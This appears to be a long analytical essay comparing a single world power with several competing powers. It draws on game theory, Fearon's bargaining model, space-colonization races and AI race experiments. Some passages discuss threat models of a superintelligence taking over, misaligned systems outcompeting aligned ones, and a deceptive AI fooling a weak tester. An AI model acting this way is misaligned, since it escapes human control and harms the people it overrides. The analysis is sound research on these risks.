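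In Hanson's extreme case of successful coordination, a strong central government keeps all colonists' personalities nearly the same for a million years. If they all want to expand slowly, the whole wave moves slowly. Without coordination, a few colonists who want to race may be enough to make it move fast. Hanson is cautious about the forecast, and estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

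Neither an agreement nor a government could rely on orders sent after the colonists left. A colony 1,000 light-years away would receive an order 1,000 years after it was sent, and could safely ignore it if colonies are easy to defend. Under the test of who can compel whom, a single power that settled the galaxy might become thousands of independent powers. That power would have to build its rules into the colonists before they left, and the rules might not last.

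Several powers could try to do the same by dividing the galaxy among themselves and inspecting each other's seeds. In the lottery example, two rivals who split the galaxy equally would each get 50 units. If they competed, each would win 50 on average but use up 25 competing. Both therefore do better under the agreement, although each would do better still if it could cheat without the other responding.

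A rival's ability to respond to a cheater depends on distance and speed. If the cheater sent a seed toward a system 100,000 light-years away at 0.9c, a rival could launch at 0.99c up to 10,000 years later and still arrive first. For a system ten light-years away, the rival would have to launch within about a year. If the cheater's seed already travelled at the maximum speed, nobody could overtake it. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce when systems are distant and seeds are slow, while nearby systems and very fast seeds would require inspections before launch.

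The powers may also have time to negotiate. In Hanson's model, colonists at the leading edge do not launch until local growth starts to slow, and he suggests the same would hold for the first departure from our solar system. Sandberg calculates that, for a journey of a billion light-years near light speed, a year's delay is worthwhile if it increases a seed's speed by about one-billionth of the speed of light. But a poorer group may not want to wait, because once everybody has mature technology, the richest group wins. A division of resources that guaranteed the poorer group a share would give it less reason to leave early.

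A single power would have an advantage here because it could set one set of rules without watching for cheating by a rival state. It would still have to stop its own citizens from launching secretly, and its rules would not bind an alien civilization. Several powers could get much the same result if their agreement met the general conditions for lasting cooperation, including reliable inspection before any launch.

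## Philosophical arguments that a single power would choose better

A single power could avoid races and waste but still make poor use of what it saved. Optimists argue that it would also choose better, because it could wait before doing anything irreversible, use the time to work out what is worth doing, and then act on its conclusions without anyone stopping it.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord popularized a version of this idea in *The Precipice* (2020). A forum post about the book, *what is existential security*, explains that he wants humanity to first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Next comes the long reflection, which Ord describes in the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection* as a time to consider, without hurry, which possible future would best fulfill humanity's potential. People would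 set out to create that future only after the reflection. Ord suggests that it last centuries or more, and the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested perhaps a million years.

Even a very long delay might lose little. Ten thousand years is the same share of a billion-year future as seven hours is of an 80-year life. Suppose each year of waiting loses a billionth of what a civilization could ever achieve, because distant galaxies move out of reach. Waiting 10,000 years would then lose one part in 100,000. If reflection raised the value of the future from 10% to 11% of the maximum, the gain would be one part in 100, or 1,000 times the loss. But this calculation is for a civilization without rivals. A rival that did not wait could use those 10,000 years to claim everything nearby.

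Everybody would also have to avoid dangerous technology for the whole period. If one group used a technology with a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying humanity each year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. If the annual risk were one in a million, its chance of surviving would be 99%. A single power could ban the technology, while several powers would have to agree on a ban and keep to it for longer than any state has existed.

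The plan may also be circular. According to *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the idea, critics object that reaching existential security could require irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and human enhancement, which are the decisions people were supposed to postpone. The entry credits this objection to Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* and Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Stocker points out that MacAskill imagines people improving their own intellects before they reflect, although whether to do so should be one of the main questions. Setting up a singleton to gain time to think has the same problem, because nobody would have reflected for long on whether to have one.

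### How competition affects deliberation

Competition leaves people less time to think and changes how they think. Groups that need to win wars or elections tend to adopt beliefs that spread easily, and they may hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. Without that pressure, they could wait for an AI whose judgment they had reason to trust. If two rivals try to work out what is right through discussion, each has a motive to mislead the other, and to become smarter quickly so that it can mislead better.

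Competition can also end before the rivals reach an agreement. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. Each values a guaranteed half at 80. While neither knows who will win, both prefer to share, because 80 is more than the 50 they can expect from competing. But if one becomes sure of winning before they agree, it would give up 20 by sharing, so it has no reason to sign.

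One proposed remedy keeps the rivals but separates deliberation from competition. Each side would leave the competing to AI systems that earned money and kept it safe, while its people thought at their own pace and eventually told the AI what to do with the resources. This resembles the strategy of space colonists who expand first and decide later what to do with the stars they hold. If the remedy worked perfectly, a slow, careful thinker would lose nothing by having rivals, and several powers could deliberate as well as one.

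Decoupling would need AI that reliably does what its owners intend, and even that might not be enough. An AI can keep out an army, but if it also blocked every attempt to influence its owners, it would block good arguments they could learn from. In a strange enough conflict, the AI might be unable to infer what its owners wanted, and they would have to decide in a hurry after all. Decoupling also would not make the race itself safer.

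Persuasion, one of the main ways in which competition corrupts thinking, is a problem for a single power as well. Unity removes the threat of invasion, but citizens would still argue about what to do, and a faction that manipulated the others could gain control of everything.

Competition also corrects some mistakes. Groups with badly wrong ideas about the world usually lose influence to groups with more accurate ones, and a world in which nobody could lose resources would give up this check. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises the related concern that restricting physical progress during the reflection could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. The argument that competition corrects mistakes is more convincing for beliefs about the physical world than for moral beliefs, because a society with bad values may do very well, and competition will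 favor those values if they help to win wars.

### Whether a power that could deliberate would do so

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research organization Forethought, considers whether people would come to understand what makes the future good and would want to act on it. A surprising number of readers of earlier drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably do both under the right conditions. However, a ruler with unlimited time may have no interest in moral philosophy.

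MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a single power would choose better. If there are objective moral truths, they might seem alien to most people. A ruler who expected to feel bound by such a truth could avoid learning it, and one who did not feel bound could learn it and carry on as before. If there are no objective moral truths, people who begin with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Two people could both decide to create as much happiness as possible and still disagree about which of a vast range of experiences are the happiest.

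People today widely agree that health and wealth are good. But both help with almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them and has to decide what to use them for.

A more hopeful argument is that someone who owned a galaxy would soon run out of personal wants and might spend the rest on doing good. But those wants might never run out, since a ruler could want ever more shrines to himself. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, since a ruler of galaxies would be vastly richer, but it doesn't suggest that wealth automatically makes people generous.

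Very intelligent AI advisers could correct a ruler's factual errors. But politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and a ruler could do the same with AI. *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that humans lack a workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realize how bad they are. A ruler who saw no need for reflection would be unlikely to spend 10,000 years on it.

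Under a single power, officials may compete with each other as states did before. A singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, but that does not protect the individuals who run it. An official who spends ten years studying ethics could lose the job to one who spends them recruiting allies. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post that also invites applications for Foresight Institute grants, warns that giving one organization ultimate power would cause an intense internal struggle for control, often favoring the most ruthless.

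This objection has less force against a singleton run by one mind with stable goals, such as a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). Such a singleton could deliberate without having to guard against rivals, but it would do so only if its original goals gave it a reason to.

### When a single power goes wrong

Bostrom himself gives reasons to fear a singleton. When a state goes bad, other states can limit the damage. They may overtake it economically or invade it, and some of its people may emigrate. Discoveries made elsewhere gradually reach it, and the example of happier societies can inspire reform or revolution. If a single power governs the whole world and goes bad, none of this can happen. Bostrom also mentions the extra bureaucracy, and the danger that somebody will try to create a singleton by force while others are strong enough to resist.

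An invented example shows how much the chance of recovery matters. Suppose that each decade, a good state has a 1% chance of turning bad and a bad state has a 5% chance of recovering with its neighbors' help. In the long run, each state is good five-sixths of the time. A single power with the same 1% risk and no chance of recovery has only a 37% chance of still being good after 1,000 years, and after 10,000 years it has almost certainly turned bad. But if it halves its risk every century, it has about an 82% chance of staying good forever. In this example, a single power can therefore do about as well as a group of states, but only if it keeps getting better at governing itself.

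Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. It might, for example, be a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and otherwise stayed almost unnoticeable. This is a good answer to the charge that a single power would make societies uniform, because regions could try out different laws, learn from each other and compete for residents without building armies.

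Internal diversity is a weaker answer to the fear of a bad singleton. A singleton can end the diversity it permits, and a bad one has the strongest reasons to do so. It could close internal borders and suppress any region that set an attractive example. Bostrom notes that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable, in which case a mistake could last as long as the singleton did.

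### One superintelligence or many

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses a thought experiment to compare the risks of one superintelligence surviving with those of many surviving. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be safer with these advocates. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people and their AI allies might do the same.

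The comparison depends on how many aligned systems humanity needs. The table below assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| What humanity needs to survive | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned system | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| At least a fifth of the systems aligned | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Every system aligned | 10% | One in ten billion | Practically zero |

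With a large enough population, the aligned share is almost certain to be close to 10%. That is enough if a small minority of friendly systems can protect people, but not if they need to be a fifth of the total. The bottom row applies if attack is so easy that a single hostile system can kill everyone. Defensive advantage also determined whether a power could safely stop racing for space, and it matters here for much the same reason.

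Independence is also doubtful. Developers copy each other's methods, so a hidden flaw in a common method could affect every system at once. In the extreme case, either all of them are aligned or none are, so every number in the table would be 10% and having many systems would give no protection against failure.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between superintelligences might kill humans who were not its targets. If humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving with many systems without such a war, the chance of war would have to exceed 80% for a single system to be safer. They admit that a single system could be safer, but tentatively judge that several are better.

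Most of their paper is about which outcome is more likely. In their basic model, the first superintelligence prepares an attack, and the second starts later and prepares a defense. The first becomes the only one if it finishes its attack before the second finishes its defense. With average times of 30 days for the attack, 15 for the delay before the second starts, and 3 for the defense, the chance of ending up with one superintelligence is about 0.3%, given modest uncertainty about each time. If the attack takes 6 days and the delay is 60, the chance is nearly 100%. People who prefer several powers may therefore need to keep the leaders close together, but that closeness is also what makes the race dangerous in many models.

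Defenders of a world with many AI systems also argue that it lets people learn from mistakes. A system that took over the world would have to be aligned on the first attempt, and engineers seldom get anything difficult right without trial and error. If no system can take over, developers can study the failures of early systems and build better ones, while the aligned systems contain the misaligned ones.

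But the share of aligned systems may shrink over time. A system that spends resources on helping people has less to spend on growth, and even a tiny yearly disadvantage would add up, as it would for conscious minds competing with unconscious ones. Having several superintelligences may therefore be safer at first and more dangerous later, unless the aligned ones can protect what they have without growing as fast as the others.

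*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes further dangers of putting one organization in charge. The organization could lock in values that much of the world rejects, stagnate as large institutions often do, and become a very tempting target for attack. It might also test its systems less thoroughly than many independent groups would, and so be easier for a deceptive AI to fool. A rival that expected it to take over might attack first, though this danger would end if the organization succeeded in becoming the single power.

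The post also acknowledges the dangers of having several powers, including many groups becoming able to make devastating weapons and constant attempts at takeover. It says the two sets of risks are hard to compare and calls only for more attention to worlds with several powers. That request is reasonable, but a longer list of risks for one side does not show that it is riskier.

### Compromise between different values

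People whose values do not converge might still reach a very good future by bargaining. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would consider the result nearly ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of trade is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible.

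Compromise only works if someone taking part holds the right values. Suppose one person in 100 does. A dictator picked at random has a 1% chance of holding them, while a random group of 100 people has a 63% chance of including at least one person who does. For this reason, Forethought lists concentration of power among the main obstacles to a good compromise.

Concentration of power is different from polarity, however. A world republic could divide influence among billions of people, while a world with two dictators would represent only two people's values. A republic might also be better at trade, since its courts could enforce the bargains, but a majority could ban things that only a minority values. The argument from compromise therefore favors many decision-makers, but it doesn't show whether they should belong to one power or several.

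Some values are also hard to combine. A group that wants as much of the universe as possible for its own purposes loses something with every galaxy it trades away. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer environmentalists.

Threats could do more harm than failed trades. If one power cares about suffering and another does not, the second can threaten to create suffering unless the first gives in to its demands. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. A single power could outlaw threats, but Forethought isn't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

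Arguments about convergence and trade led MacAskill to raise his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. He once put the future's expected value at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%. That still implies that most of the possible value will probably be lost.

### Better on average, or only more extreme

A single power could make the future better on average, or it could only make very good and very bad futures more likely. Suppose any power has a 20% chance of using its resources well, and a future in which all resources are used well is worth 100. With one power, the future has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and an 80% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is 20. With four equal and independent powers, the expected value is still 20, but the chance of complete failure falls to 41% and the chance of complete success to 0.16%.

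The average changes only if the number of powers affects how well they choose or how much their choices achieve:

| Assumption | Expected value with one power | Expected value with four |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on choices or resources | 20 | 20 |
| Competition destroys 30% of the value | 20 | 14 |
| Time to reflect raises a single power's chance of choosing well to 30% | 30 | 20 |
| A struggle for control lowers that chance to 10% | 10 | 20 |
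| One good power out of four can trade its way to a future worth 80 | 20 | 47 |

The last assumption makes the biggest difference, and it depends more on what the good power values than on relations between the powers. If its values need only a small share of resources, or are compatible with what the others want, four chances to include a good power are much better than one. If they require nearly everything, trade adds little and the expected value stays close to 20.

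The argument that a single power would make the future better on average is stronger for avoiding waste and disaster than for choosing wisely. Races between powers can destroy value whatever those powers want. To expect better choices, we also have to believe that the people or machines in charge would want to reflect, would be safe from their own colleagues while they did, and would act on an answer they disliked.

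Someone unsure about these arguments might want to keep several powers for now, because they could still unite later, while a stable singleton might never break up. But uniting may become impossible once independent colonists have left for distant stars.

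## Arguments that several powers could escape competitive pressure

Keeping several powers is a bad choice if competition between them eventually decides how everyone lives. Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this. First, a world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Second, several powers could agree to ban them and keep to the agreement, which he calls strong multilateral coordination. Third, each power could be so hard to attack that it could safely ignore what the others did. He calls this strong defensive advantage, meaning that technology makes territory or resources much easier to hold than to seize.

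Several powers could escape competition through either coordination or defense, so the claim that only a single power can escape it requires both to fail. World government, coordination and defense would each still not guarantee a future that leaders had chosen. A world government might allow competition to continue, and leaders who were free to choose would still need to know a great deal about the long-run effects of their choices.

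### The chance that every escape fails

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each of these probabilities is 50%, the bound is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If each is 20%, the bound is 0.8%. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, but he doesn't defend any particular numbers. The formula applies only if humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the 12.5% bound falls to 10%.

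Under the same invented numbers, a world without a world government has a 75% chance of having strong coordination or strong defense. Polarity would matter in that case, but most worlds with several powers would have a way to escape competitive pressure.

The product is a lower bound only if competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. If it won 60% of the time in such worlds, they would contribute 7.5% instead of 12.5%. There are several reasons to doubt that it always wins:

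- Competition might favor what people would have chosen anyway, as it did when national power came to depend on educated citizens.
- Selection might be too weak. Assadi notes that some constitutions and religions have kept features for centuries that do not seem especially competitive, though he suspects that this may not last. A world with three long-lived powers would also give selection much less to work on than a market with thousands of companies.
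- AGI could preserve a power's values by correcting copying errors and undoing any drift in its own goals. Competition then couldn't change what the power wanted, but a rival could still take its resources.
- The conditions come in degrees. A moderate defensive advantage and a few partial treaties might be enough together, yet the formula treats such a world as one in which everything failed.

These doubts weaken the bound less over the next billion years than over the next few centuries, because small pressures have more time to act. But "always" is a strong claim, so 12.5% is better read as a rough estimate for someone with those beliefs than as a strict minimum.

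### Why rational rivals fail to agree

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. Each side would lose 20 by fighting, as in Fearon's example, and the winner would take the whole prize. If both believe that A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from a war and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 40 and 80. A 60–40 split, for example, would leave each side 20 better off than a war.

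In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer to war any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. This requires that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks truly indivisible prizes are rare, because states can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that both sides prefer some agreements to war even when the prize is indivisible, but they lack a way to commit to those agreements. For instance, the loser of a lottery might refuse to hand over the prize.

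The table shows how the range can disappear or grow while the prize and the costs of war stay the same. Each side's minimum is what it could expect to get from starting a war.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Possible split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think A has a 60% chance of winning | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| A thinks its chance is 60%, and B thinks its own is 90% | 40 | 70 | No |
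| A wins 85% of the time if it attacks first, and 35% if B does | 65 | 45 | No |
| A wins 50% of the time if it attacks first, and 70% if B does | 30 | 10 | Yes |

The second row shows the effect of private information. Each side knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and neither has much reason to believe what the other says, because each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan could not prove the quality of its forces by announcing it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

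Fearon himself is cautious about how often secret military strength causes war. He knows of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. Powell adds that secrets are a poor explanation for long wars, since both sides learn a lot about each other in a few years of fighting. Britain fought Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted.

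In the third row, neither side has hidden information for the other to discover. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. The threat of future punishment doesn't help, because the victim won't be there to carry it out. This limits the conditional restraint that lets watchful firms stop racing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post, argues that both of Fearon's problems, especially commitment, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have often made peace impossible, though they may leave less room for a deal.

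### Rising powers and broken promises

A promise is also hard to believe when the power making it is about to get much stronger. Suppose the prize yields 10 a year and each year's yield is worth 90% as much as the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 100. B has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 by fighting, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to it. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 80% and stay there. War would then be worth 20 − 20 = 0 to B, so A could demand the whole prize. Before then, A can give B at most this year's yield of 10. B prefers 30 to 10 and attacks now, although both sides would be better off if A could bind itself to share later.

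If A's chance rises only to 55%, B can still insist on a quarter of the prize from next year on. That share and this year's yield are together worth 32.5, so B does not attack. Powell shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, links preventive wars, first strikes, and disputes over territory that makes its owner stronger.

Assadi gives an example of the last kind. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they might divide the disputed resources 60–40. But the favored country could use its 60% to grow stronger and then demand more. Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes military strength. Transferring a mountain pass that controls an invasion route might do this, but transferring farmland one field at a time would not.

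Even a peaceful bargain would not end competition, because the division depends on military strength. Suppose a power that adopts some unpleasant practice alone raises its chance of winning a war by 15 percentage points but loses 10 points' worth of what it values. If A adopts the practice alone, it can bargain for 75 instead of 60 and gains 5 points overall. B has the same incentive. If both adopt it, the division returns to 60–40 and each has lost 10 points. The powers have avoided war but still moved toward a future that neither wanted. To escape this, they have to agree on the practices as well as the division.

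Powell points out that a power may also attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it. If A and B split the prize equally but each spends 3 a year on arms, arms cost each of them 30 in total, so peace is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to each. An evenly matched war that ended the threat would be worth 30 to each. If an agreement cut arms spending to 1 a year, peace would be worth 40, and neither would want to fight.

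Fearon concludes that anyone who says that having several great powers causes war between rational states must show how it creates an information problem or a commitment problem that the states cannot solve. Having more than one power makes such problems possible, but how serious they are depends on secrecy, the advantage of striking first and how quickly power shifts.

While technology is advancing quickly, the speed of change may therefore matter more than the number of powers. If technology eventually stops improving, large shifts in power may become rarer and promises easier to believe. But slower change also gives selection more time to eliminate less competitive practices, so the powers would have to reach an agreement during this calmer period.

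### Tools for proving and promising

Some remedies address the problem of private information. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing information that would make retaliation easier to prevent. Assadi suggests that a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help. Reliable lie detectors could let leaders show how determined they are, and AI assistants could help them avoid misjudgments like those of 1914, when several governments expected a limited war.

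But Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favor honesty or deception in the long run. A cryptographic proof also covers only the data it is given, so an inspector would still have to check that the data described real submarines.

Other remedies would help powers keep their commitments. Jon Hovi and his collaborators, whose work Assadi describes, proposed that countries joining a climate treaty put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they break the treaty. Countries could do the same for a peace treaty. A large enough deposit would deter racing as the fine in the first payoff table does, but without a world government to impose the penalty.

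A deposit works less well against a power that expects to dominate the world, because that power will not care much about losing some money and might seize the deposit anyway. Someone whom neither side can bully also has to hold the money and decide who has cheated. Assadi mentions cryptographic escrow, which needs no trusted bank. Its main users today are criminals, and he says only that it might become robust enough for states.

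Rivals might instead build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement by themselves, an idea that Assadi credits to Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each side would have to be sure the other had not sabotaged the shared machine. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard this could be. Contestants had to write harmless-looking software for a detector that checked whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analyzed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. A state could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling fake weapons while keeping its real ones. Programming languages that allow mathematical checks might have blocked the trick, but people could still be deceived about what the checks proved.

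AGI systems that could read each other's source code might not need a separate machine. One could commit to holding back if the other's code shows that it will do the same, and the other could confirm this commitment before acting. Some futurists expect this to make cooperation between advanced AI systems almost automatic, which would make an evolutionary future very unlikely.

Assadi is not convinced that AI systems could learn each other's intentions by reading each other's code. If these systems resemble today's machine learning on a far larger scale, they may learn as little from the code as we learn about a person's intentions from a brain scan. They might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because this would help them make deals. But a power would also need to know that the code it had read was the code actually running, and that no other system elsewhere was ready to act on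 different instructions.

All of these schemes work best when, as in the race models, a power can catch a cheater in time to respond.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

Some agreements can enforce themselves because each side keeps something that the other wants. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such an agreement between two states developing AI. In the model, research produces useful discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", which gives it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other.

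Under the agreement, the weaker state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the weaker state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. The weaker state gets safe, tested technology without paying for research, and the leader gets to transformative AI first. There are also fewer accidents, because only the leader runs experiments.

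In some cases, an agreement works only if the gap between the leader and the weaker state is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the weaker state would rather try to overtake it. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is confident enough of winning that it prefers to share nothing. Lower stakes can also make agreement harder. When the cost of losing in this example falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share, however large or small its lead, because it no longer worries enough about a race to make a deal.

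Paying the weaker state to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds, though in other cases only payments work. The leader may get so far ahead that the weaker state would give up without being paid, and the leader would then stop paying. The weaker state can foresee this and would start racing before then. The leader, foreseeing that, would stop paying even earlier, and so on, until the agreement fails from the first day. Shared knowledge keeps the weaker state close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep the agreement.

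The agreement can survive without perfect inspections. If the leader cannot see whether the weaker state is doing secret research, the agreement can still hold, provided transformative AI is many steps away or accidents are likely or damaging enough. If the weaker state cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over at fixed intervals.

Stafford and Trager compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for promised help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty is probably only part of the reason so few have, since alliances also protect many of the others. The evidence on the exchange itself is mixed. Some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds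 that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons program.

This agreement has a serious weakness as a way for several powers to escape competition, because the weaker state gives up the decisive technology. If transformative AI lets its owner dominate the world, the agreement still leads to a single power, though by a safer route. If it brings only a large advantage, several powers remain, but the weaker one has lost much of its bargaining strength and may be unable to hold the leader to any later promise.

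### Wanting the same things, or having enough

Powers that want the same future have less to fight over. In Assadi's example, two socialists who want to educate the public would share a printing press, but a socialist and a conservative would not. If their disagreement is really about which policies work, better social science might bring them together. This would not require people to converge on moral values, a convergence that the arguments about compromise gave reasons to doubt. But even people with identical goals can fail to coordinate if they have different information or can't supervise the work.

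Wealth could also make rivals less willing to fight. Economists often assume that each doubling of someone's wealth adds the same amount to their well-being. If well-being is the natural logarithm of wealth, measured in multiples of subsistence, and death counts as zero, a person with 10 times subsistence would accept up to a 15% risk of death for a 50% increase in wealth. A person with 1,000 times subsistence would accept at most 5.5%, because they would gain the same amount of well-being but have more to lose.

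The argument depends on that assumption about well-being. Assadi warns that people's tendency to tire of extra wealth reflects present human psychology and could change. Competition itself might favor leaders or machines that never have enough. The argument also requires wealth per person to stay high, but free copying of workers could push it down to subsistence. A world would then have to escape competition among workers before wealth could help it escape competition among powers.

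### Defense strong enough to ignore rivals

Strong defense could shield a power from competitive pressure without any agreement between powers. Assadi's historical example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farming societies did not yet have ships that could reach them. That protection ended once such ships arrived. A modern example is North Korea. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than that ratio suggests.

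How strong a power's defense must be depends on how long its rivals keep growing. If a rival grows 1% a year faster, it will be three times as large after 110 years, 20 times as large after about 300, and 1,000 times as large after about 700. A power that could hold off a rival 20 times its size would be safe for about 300 years. It would be safe forever only if its rival's growth stopped before the ratio reached 20, perhaps because no unclaimed resources were left.

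Powers with uncompetitive values could follow the strategy of the patient space colonists, competing now and pursuing those values once they are secure. Assadi notes that this works only for people willing to give up consumption today for benefits very far in the future. They might have to wait a long time, since one possible source of lasting security is the expansion of the universe, which will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years.

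Defense makes agreement easier too. In the last row of the bargaining table, where attackers do worse than defenders, the two minimums add up to only 40, which leaves more room for a deal than when the order of attack makes no difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance of strong defense, and coordination succeeds 70% of the time with it and 30% without it. Coordination still fails half the time overall, but 70% of those failures happen in worlds with weak defense. If there is a 50% chance of no world government, as before, Assadi's bound becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%. Treating the escapes as independent makes the future look safer than it is, because they tend to fail together.

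Nobody could stop a power with secure borders from mistreating its own people. Secure borders also offer no protection against an accident or an engineered disease that spreads everywhere. Strong defense could prevent value erosion and still barely weaken the arms-race argument.

### Whether cooperating powers still count as several

If several powers coordinate well enough to escape competition, they may no longer count as several. Bostrom counts a self-enforcing code as a singleton, but such a code has to make the whole world act together toward common goals, and a treaty against one weapon would fall well short of that. An agreement that prevented an evolutionary future could easily qualify, however, because it might have to cover every practice that gives an advantage, including those nobody has invented yet, and keep working indefinitely.

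The claim that only a single power can escape competition would then be about coordination, not number.

Counting powers by who can compel whom makes their number matter again, because some of the remedies keep several powers in place and others replace them with one. States that put money in escrow are still several powers, because any of them can forfeit the deposit and leave. But if states build a treaty bot that none of them can resist, they have created a single power, even if nobody calls it a government. Assadi makes a similar distinction when he writes that global institutions able to enforce their decisions directly would have become a world government.

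The best reply, however, is to count the powers before they try to agree. The claim is then that a world that starts with several powers is less likely to end up coordinated than a world that starts with one. This causal claim could turn out to be false, but it is plausible because a single power has no rival to inspect, while two powers have one relationship to manage and five have ten. This reasoning supports only the view that more powers make coordination harder, not that they will fail to coordinate.

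Defensive advantage avoids the definitional problem, because powers that are safe behind their own defenses and ignore each other are not acting together under any definition. If such a world is possible and lasts, it is a clear case of several powers escaping competitive pressure without becoming one.

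## Experiments on rivalry, group size and risk-taking

Having more powers should make coordination harder if leaders respond to incentives roughly as they do in the models. Researchers can test part of this prediction by paying people to play small versions of the games in those models. Several experiments on markets and shared benefits vary the number of players, but the one that most resembles an AI race always uses two.

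### An AI race between two players

For that experiment, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

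From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

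These rules give the following expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A player chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the two riskier versions, both players do much better if both stay safe, but a player can beat an always-safe rival by choosing Unsafe just once. In the 10% version, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones.

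The main analysis covers 338 people's choices from the second round on. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At a maximum risk of 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

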